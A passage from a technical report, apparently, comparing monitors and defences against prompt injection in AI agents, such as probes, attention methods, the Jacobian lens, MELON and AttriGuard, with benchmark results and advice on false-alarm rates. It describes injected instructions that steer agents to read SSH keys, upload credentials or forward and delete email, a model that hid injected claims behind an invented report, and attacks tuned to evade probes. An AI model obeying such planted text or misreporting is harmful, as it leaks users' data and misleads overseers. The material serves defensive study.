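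Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so a probe can easily score well on its training data, and a good score there means very little. With 4,096 entries and 1,000 examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only its accuracy on examples left out of training can show whether it learned anything.

The last step is choosing the threshold. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its probe on equal numbers of clean and contaminated texts and uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. If only one real input in a thousand is an attack, the scores from such a probe are far too high as probabilities of an attack. Subtracting ln 999, about 6.9, from $w \cdot h + b$ corrects for this and lowers a score of 0.999 to 0.5, but only works if the original scores were accurate probabilities for the balanced data. It is safer to run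 the probe on 10,000 harmless steps from the operator's own agent and place the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, which allows about one false alarm per thousand steps.

### Comparing the state before and after outside data

Users' requests also move the hidden state. In the toy example, a user's request might put it at (1.2, 0.3), and a harmless page might then move it to (1.3, 0.3). The trained probe would give this page a score of 0.69, almost as high as the attack's, even though the page barely moved the hidden state.

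Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid this by training on the change. They call the effect they are looking for task drift, meaning that outside data makes the model deviate from the user's instructions. Their monitor processes the user's request alone, then the request with the outside data, and subtracts one last-token state from the other:

$$\Delta h = h(\text{request} + \text{data}) - h(\text{request})$$

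The harmless page above has a difference of (0.1, 0), whatever the user asked for. To make the signal clearer, the researchers prompt the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and they read its hidden state just before it answers. An agent's normal run doesn't contain this prompt, so the monitor needs two runs of its own. The appendix suggests that the prompt may be unnecessary, in which case the method would need less compute.

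The probe was trained on paragraphs from a question-answering dataset, with ordinary instructions and trivia questions inserted into them. The test attacks included jailbreaks and harmful requests, which were not in the training data. On six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer, and training on 40,000 examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 cases, which included tool use and documents of over 10,000 tokens, the AUROC was 0.934, rising to 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

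In one test, the researchers compared planted questions ("please answer") with the same questions worked naturally into the text ("you may be wondering"). On the smallest model, a probe at layer 7 scored 0.58, close to guessing, while a probe at layer 23 scored 0.997. The later layers evidently carry information about whether a sentence is addressed to the model, beyond its topic and words.

The hidden states changed about as much when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried it out. In the SSH case, an alarm would therefore mean that the model had picked up a planted request, but the operator would still not know whether it would open the key.

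### Reading the outside text on its own

PIShield gives a model the outside text without the user's request, as a user message under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and reads the hidden state of the last token at one layer. Zou and colleagues choose the layer by training a probe on each one with 80% of the data and comparing accuracy on the other 20%. The idea is that instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, represent text with instructions differently from text without any. No layer worked well in the untuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which supports this explanation.

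They built 20,000 training examples from Wikipedia text and from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and compared PIShield with eight other detectors:

| Detector | False alarms, average of six clean datasets | Attacks missed, average of eight attack datasets | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 s |
| Task drift (Abdelnabi et al.) | 27.4% | 31.7% | 0.519 s |
| Attention Tracker | 32.8% | 55.3% | 0.038 s |
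| Prompt Guard (text classifier) | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 s |

Most of the false alarms from the two rival white-box methods came from the two long-document datasets, where Attention Tracker flagged 98% to 99% of clean texts. These rates depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't necessarily contradict the high AUROC in Abdelnabi and colleagues' own tests. PIShield's lead on long documents may be somewhat overstated. The researchers planted the same type of instruction three times in each attacked document to strengthen the attack, and the repetition probably also makes it easier to detect.

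Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against attacks optimised against both the model and the probe. The probe still missed at most 2% of them. But the researchers ran the optimisation for only 100 steps, and an attacker with more time and a better method might evade the probe more often.

PIShield needs a separate pass in an agent, because there the outside text follows a system prompt and a user request, although the paper claims that it needs no additional inference. The separate pass lets the customer of a closed model run PIShield on a small open-weight model, and an operator who checks each tool result separately can tell which one caused the alarm. But the same text always gets the same score, whether or not it fits the user's request.

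### Pooling over every token and layer

Collecting hidden states takes the least extra compute when they come from the model run that the serving engine is already doing. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train probes that use the hidden states from this run and learn which tokens and layers to read. The probe first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors into a single vector for the classifier.

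They compare three ways of combining vectors. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum. A scoring gate learns one weight vector $u$ per layer, gives each token's state $x_i$ a score and uses the scores to compute a weighted average:

$$s_i = \tanh(u \cdot x_i), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = \sum_i a_i x_i$$

The most elaborate version adds a small self-attention network so the vectors can interact before pooling. The table shows results on ToxicChat, a dataset of user prompts with toxic content and jailbreaks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful prompts caught, and its maximum is 100.

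| Method | Added parameters | F1, Llama-3.2-3B | F1, GPT-OSS-20B | F1, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Time per prompt, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 2,000–3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 29.7 ms |
| Scoring gate | about 0.1 million | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 30.9 ms |
| Self-attention | 26–35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 40.3 ms |

Llama alone took 26.4 ms to process a prompt and write one token. With WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, running first, the total rose to 100.3 ms. Meyoyan and Del Corro also trained the probes on WildGuard's data and tested them on ToxicChat, where the self-attention version scored 72.9 and WildGuard scored 70.8. Direct pooling fell to 53.3, so learning which hidden states to use helped most when the test data differed from the training data.

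These tests cover content moderation and sentiment on short prompts. The scoring gate could work poorly on an agent's long context, because the tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. If a planted instruction takes up 20 tokens of a 10,000-token context, it can receive at most 1.5% of the total weight. The self-attention version has no such limit, but nobody has tested it on planted instructions in a long context.

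Caching is a practical obstacle to all three methods because the engine doesn't recompute hidden states for cached tokens. For direct pooling and the scoring gate, an operator can keep a running total or maximum for each layer and update it with the new tokens at every step. The self-attention version would also need the earlier tokens' vectors.

### Drift over many turns

Some attacks spread over a conversation in which no single message looks harmful. The attacker might build trust, move towards a forbidden subject and only then make the harmful request. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, proposes to detect this from the path that the hidden state takes. At each user turn, the monitor reads the last token at a middle-to-late layer and computes five numbers:

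- the distance from the previous turn's state
- the cosine similarity of the two states, which measures whether they point in the same direction
- the total distance so far
- the change in distance since the previous turn
- the average distance per turn

If the hidden state moves from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.8) and then to (1.5, 0.2), the two moves cover distances of 0.14 and 1.34. The total distance is 1.48, and the change in distance between the moves is 1.20. A classifier made of 300 small decision trees receives these numbers along with the current hidden state.

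On 797 synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, using the five numbers raised the share of attacks caught from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% false alarms. But a probe that Kulkarni trained only on synthetic data flagged 99.1% of harmless real chats. Training on a mix of synthetic conversations, real chats and a public safety benchmark gave the best result on a mixed test set, where the probe on Qwen 2.5 32B caught 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false alarms.

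Kulkarni labelled each synthetic turn as benign, pivoting (steering towards the attack) or adversarial. With one label for the whole conversation instead, false alarms rose from 0.5–2% to 50–59%, probably because the innocent opening turns of an attack then count as malicious in training, although they look just like the opening of an ordinary chat.

Here the attacker is the person talking to the model, whereas an agent may receive a single request and then work alone for 50 steps. An operator could compute the same numbers at each step, but an agent's hidden state will change a great deal without any attack as it moves from code to emails to a web page. The total distance can also only increase, so a long harmless session may look like a short attack. The method would need training on long harmless agent sessions before anyone could rely on it to monitor agents.

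### Instructions that belong to the task

PIShield and the task-drift probe both treat an instruction in outside data as a problem, whether or not it is harmful. Abdelnabi and colleagues do so on principle, because they consider it a violation of the boundary between instructions and data when the model follows even a harmless instruction. This is often too strict for an agent, since users may want it to follow instructions in a README or a similar file. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield can produce false alarms on such harmless instructions.

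AlignSentinel has a third class, for instructions that serve the user's task, which is meant to prevent false alarms. It classifies attention features, but a hidden-state probe with three outputs could be trained on the same labels. The user's request would have to be in the context when the probe reads the hidden state. PIShield as designed could not learn the distinction, because it gives "run this script" the same score whether the user asked for an installation or a summary.

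To test the distinction, Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate examples for 80 agents in eight areas, such as coding and shopping. For each agent, about 200 tool results contain instructions that conflict with the user's task, 100 contain helpful instructions and 100 contain none. The better version of AlignSentinel processes the attention between each pair of tokens before averaging. Across three models, it missed 2% to 3% of the conflicting instructions and wrongly flagged 1% of the other results. On Qwen3-8B, a task-drift detector trained on the same examples missed 24% on average and wrongly flagged 20%, even though its training data labelled helpful instructions as harmless. The change in hidden states may show that a new instruction has arrived without clearly showing whether it is compatible with the user's original instruction.

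AlignSentinel's developers generated the benchmark they tested it on, and the benchmark's harmful instructions may conflict with the task more openly than a careful attacker's would.

### Reading words instead of training a classifier

The Jacobian lens needs no labelled attacks. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to translate a hidden state into words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They start by measuring how a small change in the state at layer $\ell$ changes the last layer's states at the same token and all later ones. These effects form a matrix, the Jacobian, which they average over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts to get $J_\ell$. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. The lens then skips the layers in between and applies the model's usual output step:

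$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Here norm rescales the vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. A defender interested in only one word can multiply the hidden state by that word's row of $W_U J_\ell$, which works like a linear probe with ready-made weights.

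One of the paper's cases involves a prompt injection that the model did not mention. During a safety test, an auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Claude searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Its answer left out these claims and reported invented research progress instead. At a position inside the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". When the user asked whether Claude had seen the results, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "disclosure". Claude's answer gave no sign that it had recognised the injection, but Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it had, and that it omitted the results for that reason.

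This single case doesn't establish how often the lens would detect an attack, and in it the model treated the planted text as suspicious. If a model treats a planted instruction as genuine, there is no obvious reason for its hidden states to represent the word "injection", so the lens might miss the attack in the cases where the agent opens the SSH key. A trained probe has a better chance of detecting those cases because its training examples can include attacks that succeeded.

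The lens also lists only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists make no sense even in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that well-practised processing can bypass the representations that the lens reads. The lens may therefore be more useful for investigating an alarm than for raising one. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company has released code for the method and, with the interpretability site Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models, so an enterprise can try it on a model it runs itself.

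### No source, but an earlier alarm

A probe's score doesn't identify the text that caused it. If the score jumps to 0.97 at the end of an agent's context, the operator can't tell whether a web page or a tool description was responsible, whereas MindGuard would identify a description and AttnLocate would identify a passage. Running the probe after every tool result narrows the search, because a sudden rise suggests that the newest text caused it. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the change in hidden states after each word. Averaged over 2,300 attacked examples, the change began to rise where the planted instruction started. But their method adds its prompt after each partial text, so each word checked requires another run. Once a probe has raised an alarm, an operator could instead compute attention rows for that step alone.

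Despite this drawback, the probe needs less data than methods that use attention. One token's state from a few layers takes up kilobytes, while attention rows over a long context take up megabytes. The state is also available as soon as the model has processed its input, so the serving software can stop the request before the model generates any output, as Meyoyan and Del Corro propose and as Attention Tracker also allows.

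An alarm at this point can also be premature. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it calls a tool, and it may reject the planted instruction in that time or accept it only later. An operator can run a second probe when the model begins a tool call, while there is still time to block the call. This probe needs training examples from that position, because the hidden state there differs from the one at the end of the input.

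## Testing a monitor before relying on it

White-box monitors can score close to 1.0 in the paper that introduces them and much lower on other data, as Attention Tracker did on AgentDojo. Before relying on a monitor, a team should define the event it should detect, then test it on data from sources not used in its training, and then estimate how many alarms it would raise in real use. The definition comes first because it determines which alarms count as false.

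### Presence, recognition and compliance

Testers can label a step in three ways, and a monitor that does well on one label can do badly on another.

| Event | Where the label comes from | In the SSH case |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The tester planted the text | The web page contains an instruction to read the key |
| Recognition | The model's reasoning or a readout of its hidden states | The model notes that the page may contain an injected instruction |
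| Compliance | What the model did | The agent calls ReadFile on the key |

Presence labels are easy to produce because the tester already knows where the planted text is. To label recognition and compliance, the tester has to run the model and examine what it wrote or did, because both depend on the model, its instructions and sometimes chance.

A suspicious remark in an agent's reasoning does not prove that the agent is safe, because the agent may still carry on regardless. A model can also obey a planted instruction without remarking on it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contains an attack, whatever the model does next. They call this exposure. They examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an attack and the probe had flagged it. As Gupta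 and Tembey summarise the result, the model's reasoning explicitly acknowledged the risk in 47.0% of these turns, but the model still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning did not discuss the risk at all.

Whether an agent will comply with an attack is also harder to predict than whether an attack is present. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B, which Gupta and Tembey also cite, exposure probes reached AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on held-out data, while probes trained on whether the attack succeeded reached 0.825 to 0.891. This may be partly because most agents generate text with some randomness. If an agent opens the SSH key in three out of ten runs from the same context, a monitor that reads the model just before it starts writing gives all ten runs the same score, which at best reflects the risk. A monitor that reads the finished tool call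 can distinguish the three runs from the other seven.

### Five methods on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls per model. Each prompt contained a task, such as summarising a document, followed by outside content under its own heading. In one attack on Gemma, the outside content was a build script with a comment requesting a step that would archive the ~/.ssh folder and other credentials and upload them, and Gemma wrote out the commands.

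A judge model compared every response twice with what the attacker had asked for, and a further pass settled the unclear cases. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. Four of the methods are PIShield, Attention Tracker, the Jacobian lens and Dong and colleagues' exposure probe. The fifth, Role Confusion, measures how closely the hidden states of outside text resemble those of a system message. The table shows AUROCs, all against the same harmless controls:

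| Method | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, failed | Qwen, successful | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, failed | Gemma, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.898 | 0.637 | 0.935 | 0.980 | 0.821 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.811 | 0.850 | 0.753 | 0.711 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.691 | 0.949 | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.887 |
| Role Confusion | 0.707 | 0.631 | 0.822 | 0.770 | 0.757 | 0.802 |
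| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.873 | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.855 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have almost the same overall score, but PIShield does much better on attacks that failed and Attention Tracker on attacks that succeeded. A buyer who saw only the overall score would miss this difference. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace and is also easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one can influence the response without standing out. If so, a presence detector may do worst on the attacks that cause harm.

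The comparison does not establish which method is best. It used a single prompt format with a clearly marked boundary between task and outside content, and it did not run agents over several steps. Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt the methods. PIShield normally reads only the outside text, but here it read the whole prompt. The Jacobian lens score was based partly on the first 20 tokens of the response, so it could not have been used to block the response before the model began writing.

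To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey also replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that worked. Each strengthened version adds an order to treat the planted instruction as the controlling request. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector's score there may depend heavily on how it reacts to that order. On Qwen they make up 7%, which makes the Qwen results safer evidence. Even on Qwen, the successful and failed attacks are different texts and may differ in length or subject.

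### Training on whether the attack worked

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, directly compared successful attacks with failed ones. They trained two probes on the same attention features, one to detect planted text and the other to predict whether the model would follow it. Across six open-weight models and four text tasks, the first probe separated attacked inputs from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. When the same score was used to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe.

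The right label mattered more than having two probes. A single probe trained on all inputs to predict breaches reached 0.949.

The distinction matters in practice if the operator blocks everything the monitor flags. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts, and with the most basic instructions, 322 of 500 attacks failed. A perfect presence detector would have blocked all 322, even though the model would have completed the user's task correctly. The two probes together blocked 12.4% of the failed attacks and let through 8 of the 178 that succeeded.

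None of the 500 attacks worked with the two strongest prompt templates, which used measures such as repeating the task after the data. Rewriting the system prompt therefore changes which attacks succeed, so an operator who does this should collect new labels and retest any monitor that predicts whether the model will comply with an attack.

The perfect presence score in the BASIS paper probably reflects an easy test, since Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on it and later did poorly on AgentDojo. When an attacker optimised text against the breach probe's scores, the share of successful attacks that the system blocked fell from 94.0% to 73.3%, though the test included only 45 successful attacks. The tasks were ones such as translation and summarisation, so none of these results cover tool calls.

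The event a monitor should detect depends on what the team will do with an alarm. To block a tool call, the team needs to know whether the model is following planted text when it makes the call. Knowing that planted text is present is enough to clean a tool result or warn a security team. Detecting planted text that the model has ignored can also be useful, because the text stays in the context and the model may follow it several steps later.

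Unnecessary alarms also do less harm when the response is mild. When their exposure probe raises an alarm, Dong and colleagues insert a short passage about injection risk at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. When there was no attack, the model completed 69.1% of tasks, compared with 65.6% before. That share fell to 54.3% when the passage was inserted at every turn, so it helped to insert it only after an alarm. An operator should test the inserted passage as a separate defence, since it changes what the model writes.

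### Leaving whole sources out of training

Developers often test a probe by shuffling all their examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. This test is misleading when the attacks and harmless texts come from different collections. If every email in the data is harmless and every chatbot role-play is an attack, a probe can score almost perfectly just by telling emails from role-plays.

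Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters using 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Some held only attacks and others only harmless text. He trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that of ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

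| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A separate test set does not solve the problem if it comes from the same source. On Llama, the official test sets that came with six of the datasets gave an AUROC of 0.997, even higher than cross-validation. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples of emails, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. A company whose agent reads email could therefore get 174 false alarms per thousand harmless messages after testing had led it to expect 8.

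Results also vary widely between sources and models, which the average doesn't show. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A buyer should therefore ask for the result on each source and on the exact model it plans to run.

Fomin could predict which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, using the same kind of hidden states that his probes use, but he does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 suspicious features hardly changed the AUROC, apparently because other features carried the same information. He tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset, and none closed the gap. Collecting data from the operator's own agent is probably a better use of time than trying to correct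 for a poor training set afterwards.

Dong and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They divided AgentDojo into 92 combinations of task area, attack and system prompt, trained their probes on only eight, and tested them on 16 in which all three elements were new. Across eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. The probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on examples from two other agent benchmarks, without retraining.

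One likely reason is that attacked and clean turns in this training set came from the same tasks, so the probe could not tell them apart by recognising the task. The amount of data also mattered. With few examples, the probe quickly did well on its training data but scored lower on the new combinations, and this gap narrowed as the training set grew.

These figures may still be a little high, because Dong and colleagues chose the layer to report for each model by its score on the 16 test combinations. The signal transferred only partly to a different format. Gupta and Tembey trained exposure probes on AgentDojo for the two models they studied, then applied them to single prompts. The overall AUROC there was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma.

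### Giving each attack a harmless twin

Holding out a source for testing does not help if every source has the same flaw, such as attacked texts that are always longer than clean ones. To rule this out, a tester can insert harmless text into the clean texts, with the same length and position as the attack.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, did this for an agent that operates a web browser from screenshots. They placed a banner with a malicious instruction on some of the screenshots and trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The probe separated these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. Li and colleagues then replaced the banner's content and ran the same probe again:

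| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC, malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish the malicious banner from gibberish. It had mostly learned to detect a banner with characters on it, and the 0.998 result did not show this. The 0.718 result is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on only five harmless instructions.

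Li and colleagues also planted instructions in tool results and in the text description of the page, where the probe scored only 0.771 and 0.705 respectively. A simple classifier with four inputs (the step number, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt and the change in length from the clean version) scored 1.000 on both, because the planted text always made the prompt longer. A monitor in real use has no clean version to compare, but the result shows that the test could not distinguish a probe that responded to the instruction's meaning from one that responded to the extra text. When Li and colleagues compared malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe gave the harmless text the higher score in 70% of cases for page descriptions and 85% for tool results.

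The study covers only one model and 20 test sessions, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the method is easy to copy. For the SSH case, a tester could prepare three versions of the web page: one with the instruction to read the key, one with an ordinary sentence of the same length, and one with a harmless instruction, such as a request to read the installation notes first. A useful monitor should score the first version clearly above the other two.

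### Testing with instructions the agent needs

False alarms on harmless instructions matter most when the agent needs those instructions to finish its task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this situation. Its 60 tasks involve shopping, managing GitHub projects and everyday errands, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a message on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. Combined with 28 attacks, the tasks give 560 test cases.

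The tasks are also longer than those in earlier benchmarks, averaging 7.1 steps compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The agent has to change its plan based on what it finds, which only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require. A defence can therefore do well on AgentDojo by keeping the agent to its original plan and ignoring all outside instructions.

That strategy fails on AgentDyn. Two text classifiers that filter tool results, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced the share of tasks the agent completed to nearly zero because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from attacks. The AgentDyn comparison includes no white-box monitors, so it does not show how many false alarms a probe or an attention-based method would raise. Dong and colleagues' probe scored an AUROC of 0.965 on a mixed test set drawn partly from AgentDyn, which is a good sign. But that overall score does not show how the probe performed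 at the steps where the agent had just read a helpful instruction.

A team can find out by running its agent on the 60 tasks without attacks and counting the alarms at those steps. It should also check how many tasks the agent completes when the monitor blocks calls, since one false alarm at the login page can end a shopping task.

### From error rates to daily alarms

Even good error rates can produce an unmanageable number of alarms when attacks are rare. AttnLocate has an average true-positive rate of 0.934 and an average false-positive rate of 0.067. Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls and one in a thousand follows a planted instruction. At those rates, the monitor catches 934 of the 1,000 attacks and misses 66. It also flags 6.7% of the 999,000 harmless calls, or about 66,900 false alarms, so only about 1.4% of all alarms are real.

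If $r$ is the share of calls that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the two rates, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r \times \mathrm{TPR}}{r \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-r) \times \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Reviewing every alarm at two minutes each would take more than 2,200 hours. Reviewers would see about 72 false alarms for every real one and would probably soon start dismissing alarms without looking closely.

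The table shows how low the false-positive rate would have to be if the monitor still caught 93.4% of attacks:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 66,933 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.5% |
| 0.0935% | 934 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

True and false alarms would be equally common if the false-positive rate were about 0.09%, roughly one seventieth of the original rate. If only one call in 100,000 were an attack, the original monitor would raise more than 7,000 false alarms for every true one. Most operators don't know how often their agents are under attack, so they should repeat the calculation with several values of $r$.

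Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the monitor miss more attacks. In Fomin's tests on Llama, a stricter threshold cut false alarms on harmless prompts from 6.8% to 3.7%, but the share of indirect injections caught fell from 66.7% to 53.1%. At one attack per thousand, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 1.0% to 1.4%. At its strictest published threshold, MindGuard catches 87.4% of attacks, with a 0.4% false alarm rate on clean contexts. If those rates held in longer sessions, about 18% of its alarms would be real at the same attack frequency.

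The calculation also depends on the event the monitor detects. Suppose ten calls per thousand have planted text in their context, but only one of those ten follows it. A monitor that perfectly detects the presence of planted text would correctly raise ten alarms, but nine would be for calls that did no harm.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false-positive rates. Li, Fan and Zhuang's probe for planted tool results had an AUROC of 0.771, but to catch 95% of the attacks it would have had to flag 84% of the harmless steps. A vendor should instead report how many attacks the monitor catches at a stated, low false-positive rate.

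Showing that a false-positive rate is low takes a lot of harmless data. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms in $n$ independent calls, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. A monitor that raises none in 1,000 calls could therefore still have a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 per million. It takes about 3,300 calls with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.09%. The test should use calls that the team did not use to choose the threshold.

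Calls from the same session are not independent, because a long document that triggers one false alarm may trigger another at the next step. The team should therefore collect harmless calls from many sessions and resample whole sessions when estimating uncertainty, as Li, Fan and Zhuang did.

### Results to ask for

A vendor or an internal team should be able to show:

- which event the labels record, with separate results for attacks that failed and attacks that succeeded
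- results for the exact model, reasoning setting and system prompt that will be in use
- results for each source left out of training, including at least one with agent sessions as long as the operator's own
- the score of a simple baseline that knows only text length, position and step number
- false alarms on harmless text of the same length in the same place, and on instructions the agent needs
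- the share of attacks caught at a fixed, low false-positive rate, and the number of harmless calls and sessions behind that rate
- the expected number of true and false alarms per day at several plausible attack rates
- results against an attacker who knows about the monitor and tries to evade it

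## What internal signals add to text monitoring, and what they miss

Monitors that need only text and tool calls also work on hosted models and are easier to transfer to a new model. Internal access is justified if it catches more attacks than these monitors do, or catches the same attacks faster or at lower cost.

### Rerunning the step

AttriGuard checks a tool call after the model proposes it and before any software executes it. An auxiliary model first rewrites the outside content to keep its facts but sound less like an instruction. By default, it turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into third-person statements. In the SSH case, "read ~/.ssh/id_rsa first" might become "the text states that the file ~/.ssh/id_rsa should be read first". The agent's model then repeats the step with the rewritten content and the same earlier actions. If it now proposes ReadFile on /tmp/hello.txt,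 the tool matches but the path doesn't, so another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the judge rejects the call, AttriGuard returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues.

AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for this check. When He and colleagues had the agent work directly from the rewritten text, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, because rewriting can blur details that a tool needs.

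Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed that a hijacked agent's next call hardly depends on what the user asked for, so their method, *MELON*, removes the user's request instead. It replaces the request with a neutral prompt to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it, then runs the model again on the tool results. If this masked run and the real run produce similar tool calls, MELON raises an alarm. For example, if the masked run still opens the SSH key without the request for /tmp/hello.txt, the instruction to open it must have come from the outside content. The masked run may follow the planted text immediately, while the real agent first does part of the user's task, so MELON also stores the masked calls and compares later real calls with them.

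After each tool result, AgentSentry runs the agent's next step in up to four versions, without real effects, and compares them. Each version pairs either the user's request or an audit prompt with either the original tool result or a cleaned one. AgentSentry uses the audit prompt to have the model quote any text meant to direct the agent, then deletes those passages to produce the cleaned result. It raises an alarm if the audit finds an instruction and the agent no longer makes the pending call when given the cleaned result. It also tracks these comparisons over three successive tool results, because an agent may obey an instruction several steps after reading it.

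In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, a calendar entry contained instructions to read the user's unread email, forward it and delete the sent message. The agent first looked up a contact and created the lunch event the user wanted, and it still made both calls when given the cleaned text. It did not make the next call, to read the unread email, when given the cleaned text, so AgentSentry withheld that call and let the agent finish the user's task from the cleaned text. Much of AgentSentry's usefulness comes from letting the agent continue this way. When the researchers made it stop the agent at every alarm instead, it still blocked every attack in the test, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 92.3% to 55.4%.

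### Guard models

A guard model reads the outside text and judges it without looking at what the agent does next. PromptGuard and PIGuard are small trained classifiers. PromptArmor asks an ordinary language model to remove planted instructions. He and colleagues compared them with the rerun methods on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and four types of attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Time per task |
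|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11.5 s |
| PromptGuard | 9.6% | 40.2% | 10.1 s |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 34.8% | 6.7 s |
| DataSentinel | 14.0% | 51.1% | 25.8 s |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 54.3% | 21.1 s |
| MELON | 0.3% | 54.3% | 16.6 s |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 67.4% | 32.4 s |

The times come from runs with one of the four attack types. The two classifiers appear faster than no defence, which He and colleagues attribute to the shorter contexts the classifiers leave the agent. PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks. PromptArmor did much better but added about ten seconds per task. With AttriGuard, the agent completed more harmless tasks than with no defence, but not on every model. On Llama-3.3-70B, the share completed fell from 59.8% to 54.3%.

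Guard models detect planted text even when the agent would have ignored it. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o as a guard for a GPT-4o agent and ended the session at each alarm. The guard raised no false alarms on harmless tasks and cut the attack success rate from 16.1% to 1.3%. But the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 69.1% without a defence and 58.8% with MELON, which checks for attacks only when the agent is about to act.

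### How far to trust these results

Most of these figures come from developers who were comparing their own system with its rivals. Zhang and colleagues also ran AttriGuard and MELON on AgentDojo, in a newer version with more attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, they found:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
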